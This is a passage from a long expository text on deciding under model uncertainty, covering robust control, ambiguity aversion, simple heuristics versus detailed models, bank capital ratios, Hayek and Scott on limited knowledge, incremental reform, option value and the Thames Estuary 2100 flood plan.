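When λ is 200, the adversary tests Staged by raising the chance of a flood from 10% to 16.8%. The expected loss is then 32.2, and subtracting a penalty of 4.4 leaves 27.8. When λ is 100, a given departure from the model carries a smaller penalty, so the adversary raises the chance to 27% for Staged. It raises the chance only to 12% for High, because a flood does little extra damage there. The town switches from Staged to High when λ falls below about 106.

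The top row is the worst-model rule. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore interpret this rule as the choice of someone who is cautious about which model to use but does not fear that all of them are wrong. The bottom row is the worst-outcome rule.

When there is only one structured model, the criterion becomes one that the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent had earlier adapted from control engineering. Engineers wanted controllers that would keep a machine stable even if their equations for it were slightly wrong. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2014) describes the problem as a zero-sum game in which relative entropy limits how far the model can be distorted.

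Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive their criterion from conditions on two rankings. In the first, one option beats another only if it scores better under every structured model. When λ is 100, Staged beats Low, with 14.3 against 42.9 under A and 32.9 against 185 under B. But Staged beats High under A and loses to it under B, so the first ranking leaves them unordered. The town still has to build something, so the second ranking must put every option in order. It agrees with the first wherever the first orders two options. It also satisfies a condition called caution, which favours a sure result over an uncertain one unless the first ranking supports the uncertain one. Together with some technical conditions, these requirements imply that the town judges each option by its worst score.

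### Choosing λ

λ is measured in the same units as the losses. If the town counted in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, it would have to multiply λ by a thousand to get the same choices. A λ of 100 therefore means nothing until somebody works out what kind of error it guards against.

One way to do this is to ask how easily the town could have detected the error from its records. Suppose a statistician has twenty years of records and must decide whether the river floods in 10% of years or in 16.8%, the chance the adversary uses against Staged when λ is 200. If she picks whichever rate fits the records better, she will be wrong about 32% of the time, averaged over the two cases. When λ is 100, the adversary's chance is 27%, and she will be wrong about 15% of the time. Economists call this error rate a detection error probability.

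Using the same test, the statistician would confuse models A and B about 15% of the time. If the town can't confidently rule out either model after twenty years, it can't easily dismiss an error of the size that a λ of 100 guards against, which is a reasonable argument for High. The argument would be much weaker with fifty years of records, because the statistician would then confuse a 10% chance with a 27% chance only about 5% of the time.

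The criterion does not account for possibilities that the models leave out. If A and B both assign zero probability to a burst dam, any distribution that allows one is infinitely far from them, so the adversary can never use it.

### Keeping the beliefs

The worst-model rules ignore the town's view that A is four times as likely as B. In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule, called smooth ambiguity, that uses this view. The town calculates each option's expected loss under each model, adjusts these losses so that large ones count for more, and then averages them, giving A four times the weight of B.

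Squaring is a simple example of such a curve. Low's expected losses of 4 and 40 become 16 and 1,600, and their average, weighted 80% and 20%, is 332.8. Low's score is the square root of that, 18.2. Staged scores 16.0 and High 30.6, so the town chooses Staged, although it would have chosen Low without the squaring. A steeper curve brings the rule closer to judging each option by the model that gives it the highest expected loss.

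Smooth ambiguity deals with doubt about which model is right, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show how to combine it with doubt about all the models. The town replaces the expected losses with the scores from the previous method before averaging. When λ is 100, a plain 80/20 average of these scores is about 71 for Low, 18 for Staged and 31 for High. Someone who distrusts both models can therefore still choose Staged if she thinks the more alarming model is probably the worse approximation.

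### A fixed limit on error

Distributionally robust optimisation is a related method that engineers, investors and insurers use. It sets a fixed limit on how far a distribution can be from the model, instead of penalising the distance. The user defines an "ambiguity set" of every distribution within a chosen distance of her best estimate, then picks the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss across that set.

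If the town allows for flood probabilities of up to 16.8%, the worst expected losses are 32.2 for Staged and 33.4 for High. If it allows for up to 27%, these losses are 44.4 and 35.4. The choice again changes from Staged to High as the town allows for larger errors.

A set built around a bad model may have to be very large to include the truth. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, tested this with a simulated shop that has to order stock before it knows the demand. Real demand clustered around two values, but the shop's model assumed a single bell curve. Each unsold unit costs the shop 3, and each unit it runs short costs 8. The shop had only 20 past observations, and the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times.

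Standard Bayesian updating put the centre of that curve between the two clusters, where demand rarely fell. Methods that drew their ambiguity sets around this estimate did badly unless the sets were very large, and large sets led to over-cautious orders with high costs. Dellaporta and colleagues' method, which estimates the model without assuming it is correct and uses a different measure of distance, did much better. But a method that used only the 20 observations and no model did about as well with one product, and with five it had lower average costs and less variation.

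Their method had a clearer advantage when 10% or 20% of the past data were contaminated, because the method without a model then relied on bad observations. With clean data and a correct model, the standard Bayesian versions did better. The simulations cover only simple problems, but they show that protecting against a wrong model can worsen results when the model is right.

### Which models count

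A common objection to all these methods is that somebody has to choose the set of models. Suppose a third hydrologist tells the town that the chance of a flood is 20%. The worst-model rule now gives 80 for Low, 36 for Staged and 34 for High, and the town builds High. The result is the same whether the third hydrologist is a leading expert or a crank, and ten more hydrologists who agreed with A would not change it. By contrast, a town that minimised expected loss and gave the new model a probability of 1% would raise its flood estimate from 2.8% to about 3% and keep the low levee.

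The 2025 criterion has the same weakness, because it takes the list of structured models as given. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that people who allow for too many ways a model could be wrong may be unable to say much of value about the decision. If the town set no limits on how wrong its models could be, it would be using the worst-outcome rule again, which would select High even if the chance of a flood were one in a million.

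Being cautious about one danger can also increase another. If the town pays for the high levee by closing its fire station, the worst outcome may be a fire instead of a flood. The table has no row for fires, so no rule applied to it can account for that risk. This objection is strongest against rules based only on the worst case, because adding a single disaster to the table can reverse the decision.

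### Paying not to know

Ambiguity aversion can also make people reject free information. Suppose a woman is betting on the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and she judges each bet by its lowest possible expected prize. A bet that pays $100 on "black or yellow" is worth $67 to her, because 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow. The same bet on "red or yellow" is worth only $33, because there may be no yellow balls, so she plans to bet on "black or yellow".

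Suppose that after the draw, but before she bets, somebody will tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win; otherwise, she has to choose between red and black. She applies Bayes' rule to each possible mix. The chance of red is now at least one third, since there are at most 60 black balls to the 30 red ones, but the chance of black could be zero. She therefore switches to red.

If she foresees this, she knows that hearing the news will turn her plan into a bet on "red or yellow". She now values that bet at $33 less than her original plan, so she should be willing to pay up to $33 not to be told, even though the news is true and free.

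She could avoid the problem by committing to the original bet in advance. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues similarly set aside questions of consistency over time in their main example by having an investor choose a complete plan at the start. Committing is harder for a town, because a new council can cancel the old one's levee.

In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that people can avoid such reversals if their set of models has a suitable structure. Here, the woman would have to combine every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red among the remaining balls. But her set would then include an urn in which all the balls are red, although she knows that only 30 are. She would also prefer "red or yellow" from the start, so the theory would no longer explain the choice it was meant to explain.

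The ambiguity-set method also doesn't determine how a set should change when new information arrives, as Van Oosten and Wang (2026) point out in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*. They build the set from a person's Bayesian beliefs about the models and her degree of ambiguity aversion. The set shrinks as the data make her more certain of one model.

### The Bayesian reply

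A Bayesian can avoid these problems by assigning a probability to each model and minimising expected loss. She has no reason to pay to avoid free information, since she can ignore it, and her plans stay consistent as she learns. If she worries that A and B are both too optimistic, she can add a third model.

Suppose the town gives a 10% probability to a model in which the chance of a flood is 30%, and divides the rest between A and B in the same proportions as before. The overall chance of a flood rises to about 5.5%. Staged now has the lowest expected loss, at 18.6, compared with 22.1 for Low and 31.1 for High. The town has become more cautious without using a special rule, and anyone who disagrees can dispute the 10% probability.

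With a single model, the relative-entropy criterion produces the same choices as expected utility with an exponential curve, which makes each extra pound of loss hurt more than the last. A Bayesian might therefore call the criterion ordinary risk aversion, but the two have different justifications. Longer records give a town reason to change λ if λ reflects doubt about the model, but not if it reflects only a dislike of large losses.

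The Bayesian reply is weaker if the list of models leaves out the true one. The earlier results about finite memory and unawareness imply that the town can't list every model. If it thinks every model on its list is false, it also can't interpret an 80% belief in A as an 80% chance that A is true. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest reading it as the probability that A is the best approximation on the list. The town can sensibly hold beliefs about that, but averaging the models' forecasts with these weights may not give the real chance of a flood.

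More data may lead the town to a worse choice. If it considers only A and B, and the river actually floods in 20% of years, Berk's theorem implies that the town will become almost certain of B. It will then choose Staged, which costs an average of 36 a year, although High would cost 34. Smooth ambiguity leads to the same choice, because it has no effect once the town no longer doubts which model to use. Van Oosten and Wang's sets shrink for the same reason, so they add a separate allowance, based on relative entropy, for the possibility that all the models are wrong.

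A fixed λ of 100 would lead the town to build High in this case, but it wastes money when a model is right. If A is true and the town has ruled out B, it will still choose Staged, which costs an average of 13.2 a year instead of 4. The town could reduce this waste by raising λ as its records grow, so that it always guards against errors with the same detection error probability. It should also compare the records with its models' forecasts. If B were right, there would be only about a 2.5% chance of ten or more floods in fifty years, so seeing that many would be a good reason to look for a new model before adjusting λ.

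## When simple rules do better than detailed models

A town that distrusts its models can also stop looking for the best option. In the 1950s the American social scientist Herbert Simon argued that people usually decide without looking for it. They have limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate, so they use simple rules that suit their surroundings. Simon called this bounded rationality. One such rule, satisficing, is to set a standard, which Simon called an aspiration level, look at options one at a time and take the first that meets it.

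Suppose a town needs a contractor to repair its levee, and each quote costs £500 to obtain. If quotes are spread evenly between £100,000 and £200,000, the town can calculate when to stop looking. Once it has a quote of £110,000, the next has a one-in-ten chance of being lower, and a lower quote would save £5,000 on average. The expected saving is therefore £500, which equals the cost of obtaining the quote, so the town should accept the first quote of £110,000 or less.

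But the town may not know the range of quotes. If they run from £120,000 to £220,000, none will meet its £110,000 limit, and it will go on paying for quotes forever. A satisficer might start with the same limit but raise it by £10,000 after every three rejections. She would have about a 63% chance of hiring someone within twelve quotes, for no more than £140,000.

Satisficing is therefore a stopping rule in its own right, not a failed attempt to optimise. To decide whether further searching is worthwhile, an optimiser has to know what she would find, and often she doesn't. For this reason, *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) describes bounded rationality as neither optimisation under constraints nor irrationality. But a satisficer still needs a sensible standard, because with a starting limit as high as £220,000 she would hire the first contractor she asked.

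In *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) argue that ignoring information can save effort and also improve a decision, even when the information is free.

### Bias, variance and noise

A detailed model has more numbers to estimate, and each estimate depends on which data happened to arrive. Suppose the true value at some point is *f*, and people observe *y* = *f* + *e*, where *e* is random noise that averages zero. A method fitted to one sample predicts *g*. Write *m* for its average prediction over all the samples that could have arrived. The error is then

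*y* − *g* = (*f* − *m*) + (*m* − *g*) + *e*

Squaring both sides and averaging gives

average squared error = (*f* − *m*)² + average of (*g* − *m*)² + average of *e*²

The cross terms vanish because *m* − *g* and *e* both average to zero and the new noise is independent of the old sample. The difference between *m* and *f* is the method's bias, so the first term is the bias squared. The middle term is the method's variance, which measures how much its predictions change from sample to sample. The last term is the noise, which no method can remove.

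For example, suppose 10 millimetres of rain raises a river by an average of 20 centimetres at one bridge and 24 at another, and individual storms vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 6 centimetres. One engineer estimates a separate figure for each bridge, while another uses the average of all the storms for both. The shared figure would be wrong by 2 centimetres at each bridge even with unlimited data. The table shows each method's average squared error as the sum of bias squared, variance and noise.

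| Storms on record at each bridge | Separate figures | One shared figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 + 18 + 36 = 54 | 4 + 9 + 36 = **49** |
| 4 | 0 + 9 + 36 = 45 | 4 + 4.5 + 36 = **44.5** |
| 5 | 0 + 7.2 + 36 = **43.2** | 4 + 3.6 + 36 = 43.6 |
| 20 | 0 + 1.8 + 36 = **37.8** | 4 + 0.9 + 36 = 40.9 |

The lazy engineer's model is false, but it forecasts better than the truer model until each bridge has five storms on record. The truer model then forecasts better because more data reduce variance but not bias.

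Even a detailed model with the correct form can need a very long run of data before it forecasts better than a simple one. Haldane and Madouros generated artificial share prices whose volatility depended on the previous three days. With less than about two years of data, a model that looked back only one day forecast volatility better than a model with the correct three-day form. The three-day model needed more than 100,000 trading days of data, or 400 years, to beat a much simpler model.

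A rule can also be too simple. Aikman and colleagues reproduce an example by Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton, who drew 30 noisy observations from a cubic curve based on London's temperatures in 2000. They then fitted curves of increasing complexity to the observations. Straight lines and quadratics predicted worse than a cubic. But the quadratic predicted better than a tenth-degree curve, even though only the tenth-degree curve could have matched the true curve exactly.

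### Dividing money equally

In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to calculate the mix of investments with the best balance of return and risk. An investor who uses his method has to estimate each asset's average return and volatility, and how the assets move together. She can avoid these estimates by putting an equal share of her money, 1/*N*, into each of *N* assets.

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared dividing money equally among the available assets with 14 optimising models on seven sets of returns. On held-out returns, none of the models was consistently better than equal division by any of three measures: the Sharpe ratio (the average return above a safe interest rate, divided by the volatility), the safe return that an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio, and the amount of trading required.

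*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), a draft of the same paper, gives an example of how a small error in estimating returns can lead to a much worse portfolio. Two assets both return 8% a year on average with a volatility of 20%, and they move almost exactly together (a correlation of 0.99). The best portfolio is half of each. If an investor estimates the first asset's return as 9%, under Markowitz's method she would put 635% of her money into it and bet 535% against the other. She would still earn 8% on average, but with a volatility of about 26%.

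DeMiguel and colleagues calculated how much data Markowitz's basic method would need to beat equal division, using figures typical of the US stock market. It would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) with 25 assets and more than 6,000 months with 50. Investors usually use five or ten years of data. The method does better when there are few assets, the record is long and the best portfolio would perform much better than the equal one. Markowitz himself used equal division for his retirement savings, but DeMiguel and colleagues present it as a benchmark and don't recommend it as a strategy.

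Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, reply that optimisation did poorly in the tests because of bad inputs. Averages over short, rolling samples often imply implausible future returns. They found that optimised portfolios usually beat equal division when expected returns came from longer samples, or even from simple but plausible assumptions. *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025) describes a similar reply from 2012, in which Kirby and Ostdiek gave Markowitz's method the same target return as equal division and found that it did better than equal division on most of the original datasets.

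The two sides disagree less than they seem to. DeMiguel and colleagues also found that errors in expected returns cause most of the harm, and a fixed, plausible assumption about returns reduces variance but adds some bias. The two sides still disagree about how much an investor can usefully estimate. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, find that even modest forecasting ability makes optimisation worthwhile, but an investor may not know whether she has that ability.

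In later tests, equal division has mostly been hard to beat reliably. Gelmini (2024) repeated the original study and found that changing the length of the data or the holding period was not enough to beat equal division systematically. Li took 13 methods reputed to beat it and tested them on 6,000 datasets drawn from US shares. The methods did significantly better in no more than 10% of the datasets, so some of the earlier successes may reflect the choice of data.

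Tests from 2026 gave mixed results. In *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection* (2026), equal division had the highest return and the best Sharpe ratio, 1.156, on shares in the Nasdaq 100 index, although portfolios that spread risk evenly fell less from their peaks. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 combinations of methods and goals beat equal division over six months, and 10 did over about two and a half years. Those periods are short, and the main comparison was only marginally significant (p = 0.067).

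Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* that equal weights minimise variance exactly when each item's variance plus its covariances with all the others comes to the same total. They tested this on 13 forecasts of US share returns, using a method that blends equal and optimised weights according to past errors. For forecasts one month ahead, the blend stayed close to equal weights and beat both equal and optimised weights used alone. At one and two years, optimised weights did better.

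### One good reason

Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, has studied many such rules, which he calls fast-and-frugal heuristics. One of them, take-the-best, compares two options one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides on the first clue that separates them. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person might first ask whether either is a capital, and think about their football teams only if that doesn't settle it. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the rule with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, on 20 problems. Regression fitted the known cases slightly better, with 77% correct against 75%. On new cases, take-the-best got 71% right and regression 68%.

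Take-the-best, which chooses between two options using only the most important clue on which they differ, loses little when one clue matters much more than the rest. If three yes/no clues have weights of 4, 2 and 1, each clue outweighs all the later ones combined, so adding up all the clues never changes the answer. If the weights are 3, 2 and 2, an option that passes only the last two clues should beat one that passes only the first by 4 to 3, but take-the-best rejects it.

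Doctors can use a similar rule to decide which patients with suspected heart disease need intensive care. If one segment of the electrocardiogram is raised, the patient goes there at once. Otherwise, a patient goes to intensive care only if chest pain is the main symptom and they have at least one other symptom from a short list. All other patients go to an ordinary bed. Aikman and colleagues report that this decision tree can assign patients more accurately than a logistic regression that uses all the information.

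Heuristics lose their advantage in several conditions. When the probabilities are known, a rule that ignores relevant information can't be more accurate than a correct model that uses it. With plenty of data from a stable source, a detailed model's variance shrinks, and its lower bias makes it more accurate than the heuristic. Some heuristics also work only when the person using them is partly ignorant. Picking the tennis player whose name you recognise has predicted winners better than the official rankings, but the rule is useless to an expert who recognises every player.

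Haldane and Madouros say that choosing the heuristic also takes experience, which is scarce for rare events such as banking crises. A researcher who tries fifty simple rules on old data and reports the best one may have overfitted as badly as someone with a complicated model.

### Adding up a bank's assets

A bank's capital is roughly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, so it treats every asset alike, as dividing money equally among investments does. The risk-weighted ratio gives safer assets less weight. Under the first Basel Accord, a 1988 international agreement, a corporate loan counted at its full value, a mortgage at half and many government bonds at zero.

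Suppose a bank has £4 billion of capital, £50 billion of mortgages and £50 billion of government bonds. Its leverage ratio is 4%. Its risk-weighted assets are only £25 billion, so its risk-weighted ratio is 16%, twice the accord's 8% minimum. A 4% loss on its assets would still wipe out its capital.

Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks calculate the risk weights with their own models. Haldane and Madouros estimate that a large bank may need several million parameters to calculate its capital requirements, often estimated from data covering less than a full cycle of boom and crisis. They compared the leverage ratios and risk-weighted capital ratios of about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion in assets before the 2008 crisis, 37 of which failed. The failed banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a statistically significant difference,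 while the two groups' risk-weighted ratios had not differed significantly.

Aikman and colleagues studied 116 large banks in 25 countries, of which 42 failed. For each of 11 indicators, they found the cut-off that best separated the failures from the survivors. The leverage ratio was below 4.15% at 74% of the banks that failed and 35% of those that survived, a gap of 39 percentage points. At the best cut-off for the risk-weighted ratio, the gap was about 22 points. They chose the cut-offs with hindsight, so both figures probably overstate how well the indicators would predict failures.

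This is weaker evidence against detailed models than it first appears. Aikman and colleagues point out that the 2006 ratios still used Basel I's few broad risk weights. In this comparison, crude risk weights therefore did worse than none, but banks' own models weren't tested.

The results also differ for smaller banks. Among some 8,500 US banks, Haldane and Madouros found that the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure but the leverage ratio was not. They suggest that small banks' risks may be easier to measure, or that an existing US leverage rule had pushed banks towards riskier assets. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio predicted failure better for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones.

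To test the models, Aikman and colleagues simulated losses on corporate loans using default rates from 1920 to 2011. Basel II's model is meant to leave a bank short of capital only once in 1,000 years. When the bank estimated default rates from the previous five years, the minimum period allowed, it ran short about ten times as often, because requirements fell during calm periods. Basel I's fixed weights never left the whole portfolio short, though they required more capital. Basel II's simpler standard weights did better than the model even when scaled to require the same average capital.

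The model did much better with about 20 years of data. It also improved with a simple floor that kept each estimated default rate at or above half its historical average. For the riskiest loans, the model outperformed the fixed weights even without a floor, but it required two to three times as much capital.

### Why regulators use both ratios

Simple rules can be exploited because it is easy to see what they ignore. If a leverage ratio of 3% were the only capital requirement, £100 of government bonds and £100 of corporate loans would each need £3 of capital. Loans usually pay more, so a bank would have a reason to sell its bonds and lend to riskier companies. The leverage ratio would then be a less reliable guide to which banks were in danger. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to lose its value as an indicator once people use it as a target.

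Banks also exploit complicated rules. If an 8% risk-weighted ratio were the only requirement, a bank would need no capital to hold the bonds, and it could borrow almost without limit to buy assets whose risk weights were too low. Aikman and colleagues add that supervisors may find this harder to spot when the rulebook is complicated.

A bank that has to meet both requirements needs £3 of capital if it holds only the bonds and £8 if it holds only the loans. For a mixed portfolio, the leverage ratio is the stricter rule when the average risk weight is below 37.5%, because 8% of 37.5% is 3%. Above that, the risk-weighted ratio is stricter. On the Bank Underground blog, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) compare using both rules to packing for a ski trip, where a coat, sunscreen and a helmet each protect against a different danger.

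A bank below the 37.5% point can still take more risk without needing more capital. Grill, Lang and Smith conclude in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability* that banks bound by a leverage rule take slightly more risk, but their extra capital more than makes up for it. Their data on EU banks suggest that the rule would significantly reduce the chance of failure among highly leveraged banks.

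The level of the requirement also matters. Haldane and Madouros calculated that a leverage ratio of about 4% would have best separated the banks that failed in the 2008 crisis from those that survived, but that the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to be safe from failure.

The current international standard, Basel III, sets a minimum leverage ratio of 3% alongside the risk-weighted requirements, with an addition for the most important global banks. Its final version, agreed in 2017, also limits how much a bank can gain from using its own models, by requiring the bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. Trapanese, in *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk*, regards the final accord as a step towards simplicity.

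Countries are adopting it at different speeds. The EU began applying most of the final rules in January 2025 and is phasing in the 72.5% floor, while the UK is due to start in January 2027. In November 2025 US regulators relaxed the leverage requirement for the parent companies of the largest banks, from 5% to 3% plus half of a surcharge based on each bank's importance to the financial system. They argued that the old requirement discouraged banks from holding and trading US government bonds, which are among their safest assets.

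## Institutions that must act on incomplete knowledge

Much of what a government would need to know to run an economy, a forest or a fishery is not written down anywhere, whereas bank regulators can at least start from a balance sheet.

### Knowledge that nobody has collected

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody ever knows everyone's wants and every method of production, though economists in the 1940s often assumed this knowledge when they asked how a planner should allocate resources. A shipper knows which steamers will sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which houses will soon come free. A planning office that tried to collect such facts would have to combine unlike things, losing the details of time and place that made the facts useful. Some knowledge is also unspoken, as when a mechanic hears that an engine is about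 to fail but cannot say what he is listening for.

Hayek used tin to show how prices help people act on incomplete knowledge. If a large mine closes, buyers compete for the remaining tin and its price rises, so firms all over the world use less of it or switch to other metals. Hardly any of them need to know that a mine has closed, because they can infer from the price alone that tin is scarcer.

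A price can reflect only what buyers and sellers believe, however, and they may all rely on the same wrong model. Before the 2008 crisis, many banks, investors and rating agencies used models in which house prices were very unlikely to fall across the whole United States at once, so mortgage bonds were priced too high. A few investors saw the mistake and bet against the bonds, but they had to pay for those bets for a long time before they were proved right. Prices also leave out costs that fall on other people, such as flood damage downstream when a farmer drains his fields.

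Planners have hoped that computers could replace the market. The Polish economist Oskar Lange wrote in a 1967 essay that a computer could solve an economy's equations in less than a second. In 2012 the statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how long detailed planning would take. He generously assumed that a computer could solve a planning problem with about 12 million variables in one second. The time needed rises roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5. Distinguishing goods by place and date could multiply the number of variables by a thousand, and the computer would then need about 30 billion seconds, or a thousand years.

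Faster machines and approximate answers would greatly shorten the calculation, and large retailers already plan the movement of millions of goods. But they take most of their prices from outside markets. A planner for the whole economy would have no such markets to rely on, and would depend on reports from factory managers who might gain by misleading her. Computing therefore weakens the claim that the calculation is too large to carry out more than it weakens Hayek's claim that nobody has the information it requires.

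### The forest that matched its model

The American political scientist James Scott studied what happens when a state acts on its simplified picture. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) opens with forestry in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Officials wanted a steady income from timber, so foresters worked out how much wood a standard tree would yield at each age and used those figures to estimate the value of whole forests. Their tables left out the plants villagers used for food, fodder and medicine.

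Foresters then changed the forest to fit the tables. They cleared the old mixed woodland and planted rows of Norway spruce, all the same age. The first crop grew very well, partly because it drew on soil the old forest had built up. The second crop did worse. Scott quotes an estimate that plantations of pure spruce lost 20% to 30% of their output, and the damage took about a century to become clear. Foresters later put up nesting boxes and brought in ant colonies to replace some of the animals that had left.

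The tables were useful as long as they only described the forest. But foresters then removed everything the tables left out, including what had kept the soil fertile and limited damage from storms and pests. For a generation, good harvests seemed to confirm the model.

Scott doesn't argue that states should stop simplifying. Officials need lists of people and addresses to vaccinate a city or send aid after a flood. He thinks the worst disasters happen when a state has great confidence in its scheme and enough power to impose it, and the people affected are too weak to resist. But private companies plant single-species forests too, and they can profit from them for decades before the harm appears. Villagers' knowledge also has limits. They might have known which plants grew under the old trees, but nobody had seen a second spruce crop.

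### Small steps

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering" because people's knowledge of society is limited. Reformers would change one institution at a time and compare the results with what they expected. A government that changes everything at once can't tell which change caused which result, and it has more to lose by admitting a mistake.

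Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that good administrators can't list every goal, option and consequence, so they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. Each office overlooks things that matter, but other offices and interest groups have reasons to point them out.

This works best if small mistakes have small effects that appear soon. Suppose a sea can support a million tonnes of a fish, and a stock of *N* thousand tonnes grows each year by

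0.4 × *N* × (1 − *N*/1,000)

The fish stock grows fastest at 500,000 tonnes, when it adds 100,000 tonnes a year. Managers raise the quota in steps of 20,000 tonnes, each time letting the stock settle at the level where growth equals the catch.

| Yearly quota (thousand tonnes) | Stock settles at (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 854 |
| 70 | 774 |
| 90 | 658 |
| 110 | 0 |

The last step looks like the others at first. It reduces the stock by 20,000 tonnes in the first year, as the previous two did, and the decline slows for about twelve years before speeding up. For two decades, the managers could still save the stock by going back to the previous quota of 90,000 tonnes. After 25 years the stock is below 342,000 tonnes, and saving it would take a much deeper cut, because the fish now add less than 90,000 tonnes to the stock each year.

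The philosophers Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner raised this objection to Lindblom in 1979. They pointed out that some policies have no effect until they cross a threshold, and that the effects of others take years to appear. A reformer therefore needs some theory of the system to know whether small steps will reveal an error in time. Popper and Lindblom are still right that a small step usually does less damage if it fails, so the managers need to take small steps and stay within a limit they have good reason to think is safe.

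### The value of waiting

Sometimes the best small step is to find out more before starting. Suppose a project will turn out to be worth either £60 million or minus £80 million, with equal probability. If a town starts it now, the expected value is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 80, a loss of £10 million. If a delay costing £5 million would reveal the project's value, the town could wait and go ahead only if it was worth £60 million. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.5 × 60 − 5, or £25 million.

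Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". It can justify waiting even when a project looks worthwhile today. If the good outcome were worth £100 million instead of £60 million, starting now would be worth £10 million on average, and waiting £45 million. A town that approved every project with a positive expected value would start now and forgo an average of £35 million.

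Imperfect information can still justify a delay. In the original example, suppose a study during the delay gives the right answer 80% of the time. The study recommends going ahead half the time, and the project is then worth an average of 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 80, or £32 million. Since the project goes ahead only half the time, the delay is worth £16 million minus its £5 million cost, or £11 million. If the study were right less than about 64% of the time, the town would do better to drop the project without waiting.

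Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that putting off the development of a natural area can have an option value, because waiting may bring better information and nobody can rebuild an old forest. But inaction can be irreversible too. A fisheries minister who waits for better data before cutting a quota may have too few fish left when the data arrive. Waiting also has no such value if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Calculating the option value requires knowing the possible outcomes and their probabilities, which long-term planners often don't know.

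### Planning for a rising Thames

Planners speak of deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, the model, the probabilities or the values at stake. London's sea defences are a well-documented case. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable steel gates across the river, has protected the city from storm tides since the 1980s. It works with about 330 kilometres of walls and embankments. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the defences protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion of property.

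Tim Reeder of the Environment Agency, which is in charge of flood defence in England, and the economist Nicola Ranger explain how the planners approached the problem. Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, contrast two ways of planning. Most planners begin with climate forecasts, work out the effects and then choose a defence. On the Thames they began with the defences and asked what rise in water level would defeat each part. They identified four thresholds:

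- the limit of the existing walls and embankments;
- the level at which the barrier would no longer protect against a storm tide with a one-in-1,000 chance each year;
- the limit of the barrier after engineers had modified it as far as they could;
- a rise of 5 metres, at which it would be hard to go on protecting London in its present form.

The planners then looked for measures to deal with each threshold and arranged these in sequences, called adaptive pathways. They used climate science to estimate when the river might reach each threshold. They estimated that extreme water levels would most likely rise by 90 centimetres by 2100. They first took 4.2 metres as the worst plausible case, then reduced it to 2.7 metres after more modelling. Reeder and Ranger report that this revision didn't change the recommendations for the near future. The revision would have had a much greater effect on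 a plan to build the best barrier for one forecast.

A pathway needs a date by which somebody must choose the next measure. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* shows in a diagram how to set that date. Planners estimate when an indicator, such as sea level, will reach the threshold, then subtract the time needed for planning and construction. Suppose a wall will be too low after another 40 centimetres of sea-level rise, and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises 8 millimetres a year, it will reach that level in 50 years, so the city can wait 20 years before deciding. At 10 millimetres a year the city can wait only ten years, and at 16 millimetres it should have decided five years ago. A cautious planner therefore bases the date on a fast rate of rise rather than the most likely rate.

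The Environment Agency published the plan in 2012. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff monitor ten indicators every five years, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, the use of the barrier and the number of people at risk. They update the whole plan every ten years. If the sea rises faster than expected, they bring the work forward but generally don't change the planned heights of the walls.

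The first full update appeared in 2023. The table compares its main deadlines with the original ones, using the 2021 monitoring report, the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and the current plan.

| Work or decision | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
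| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

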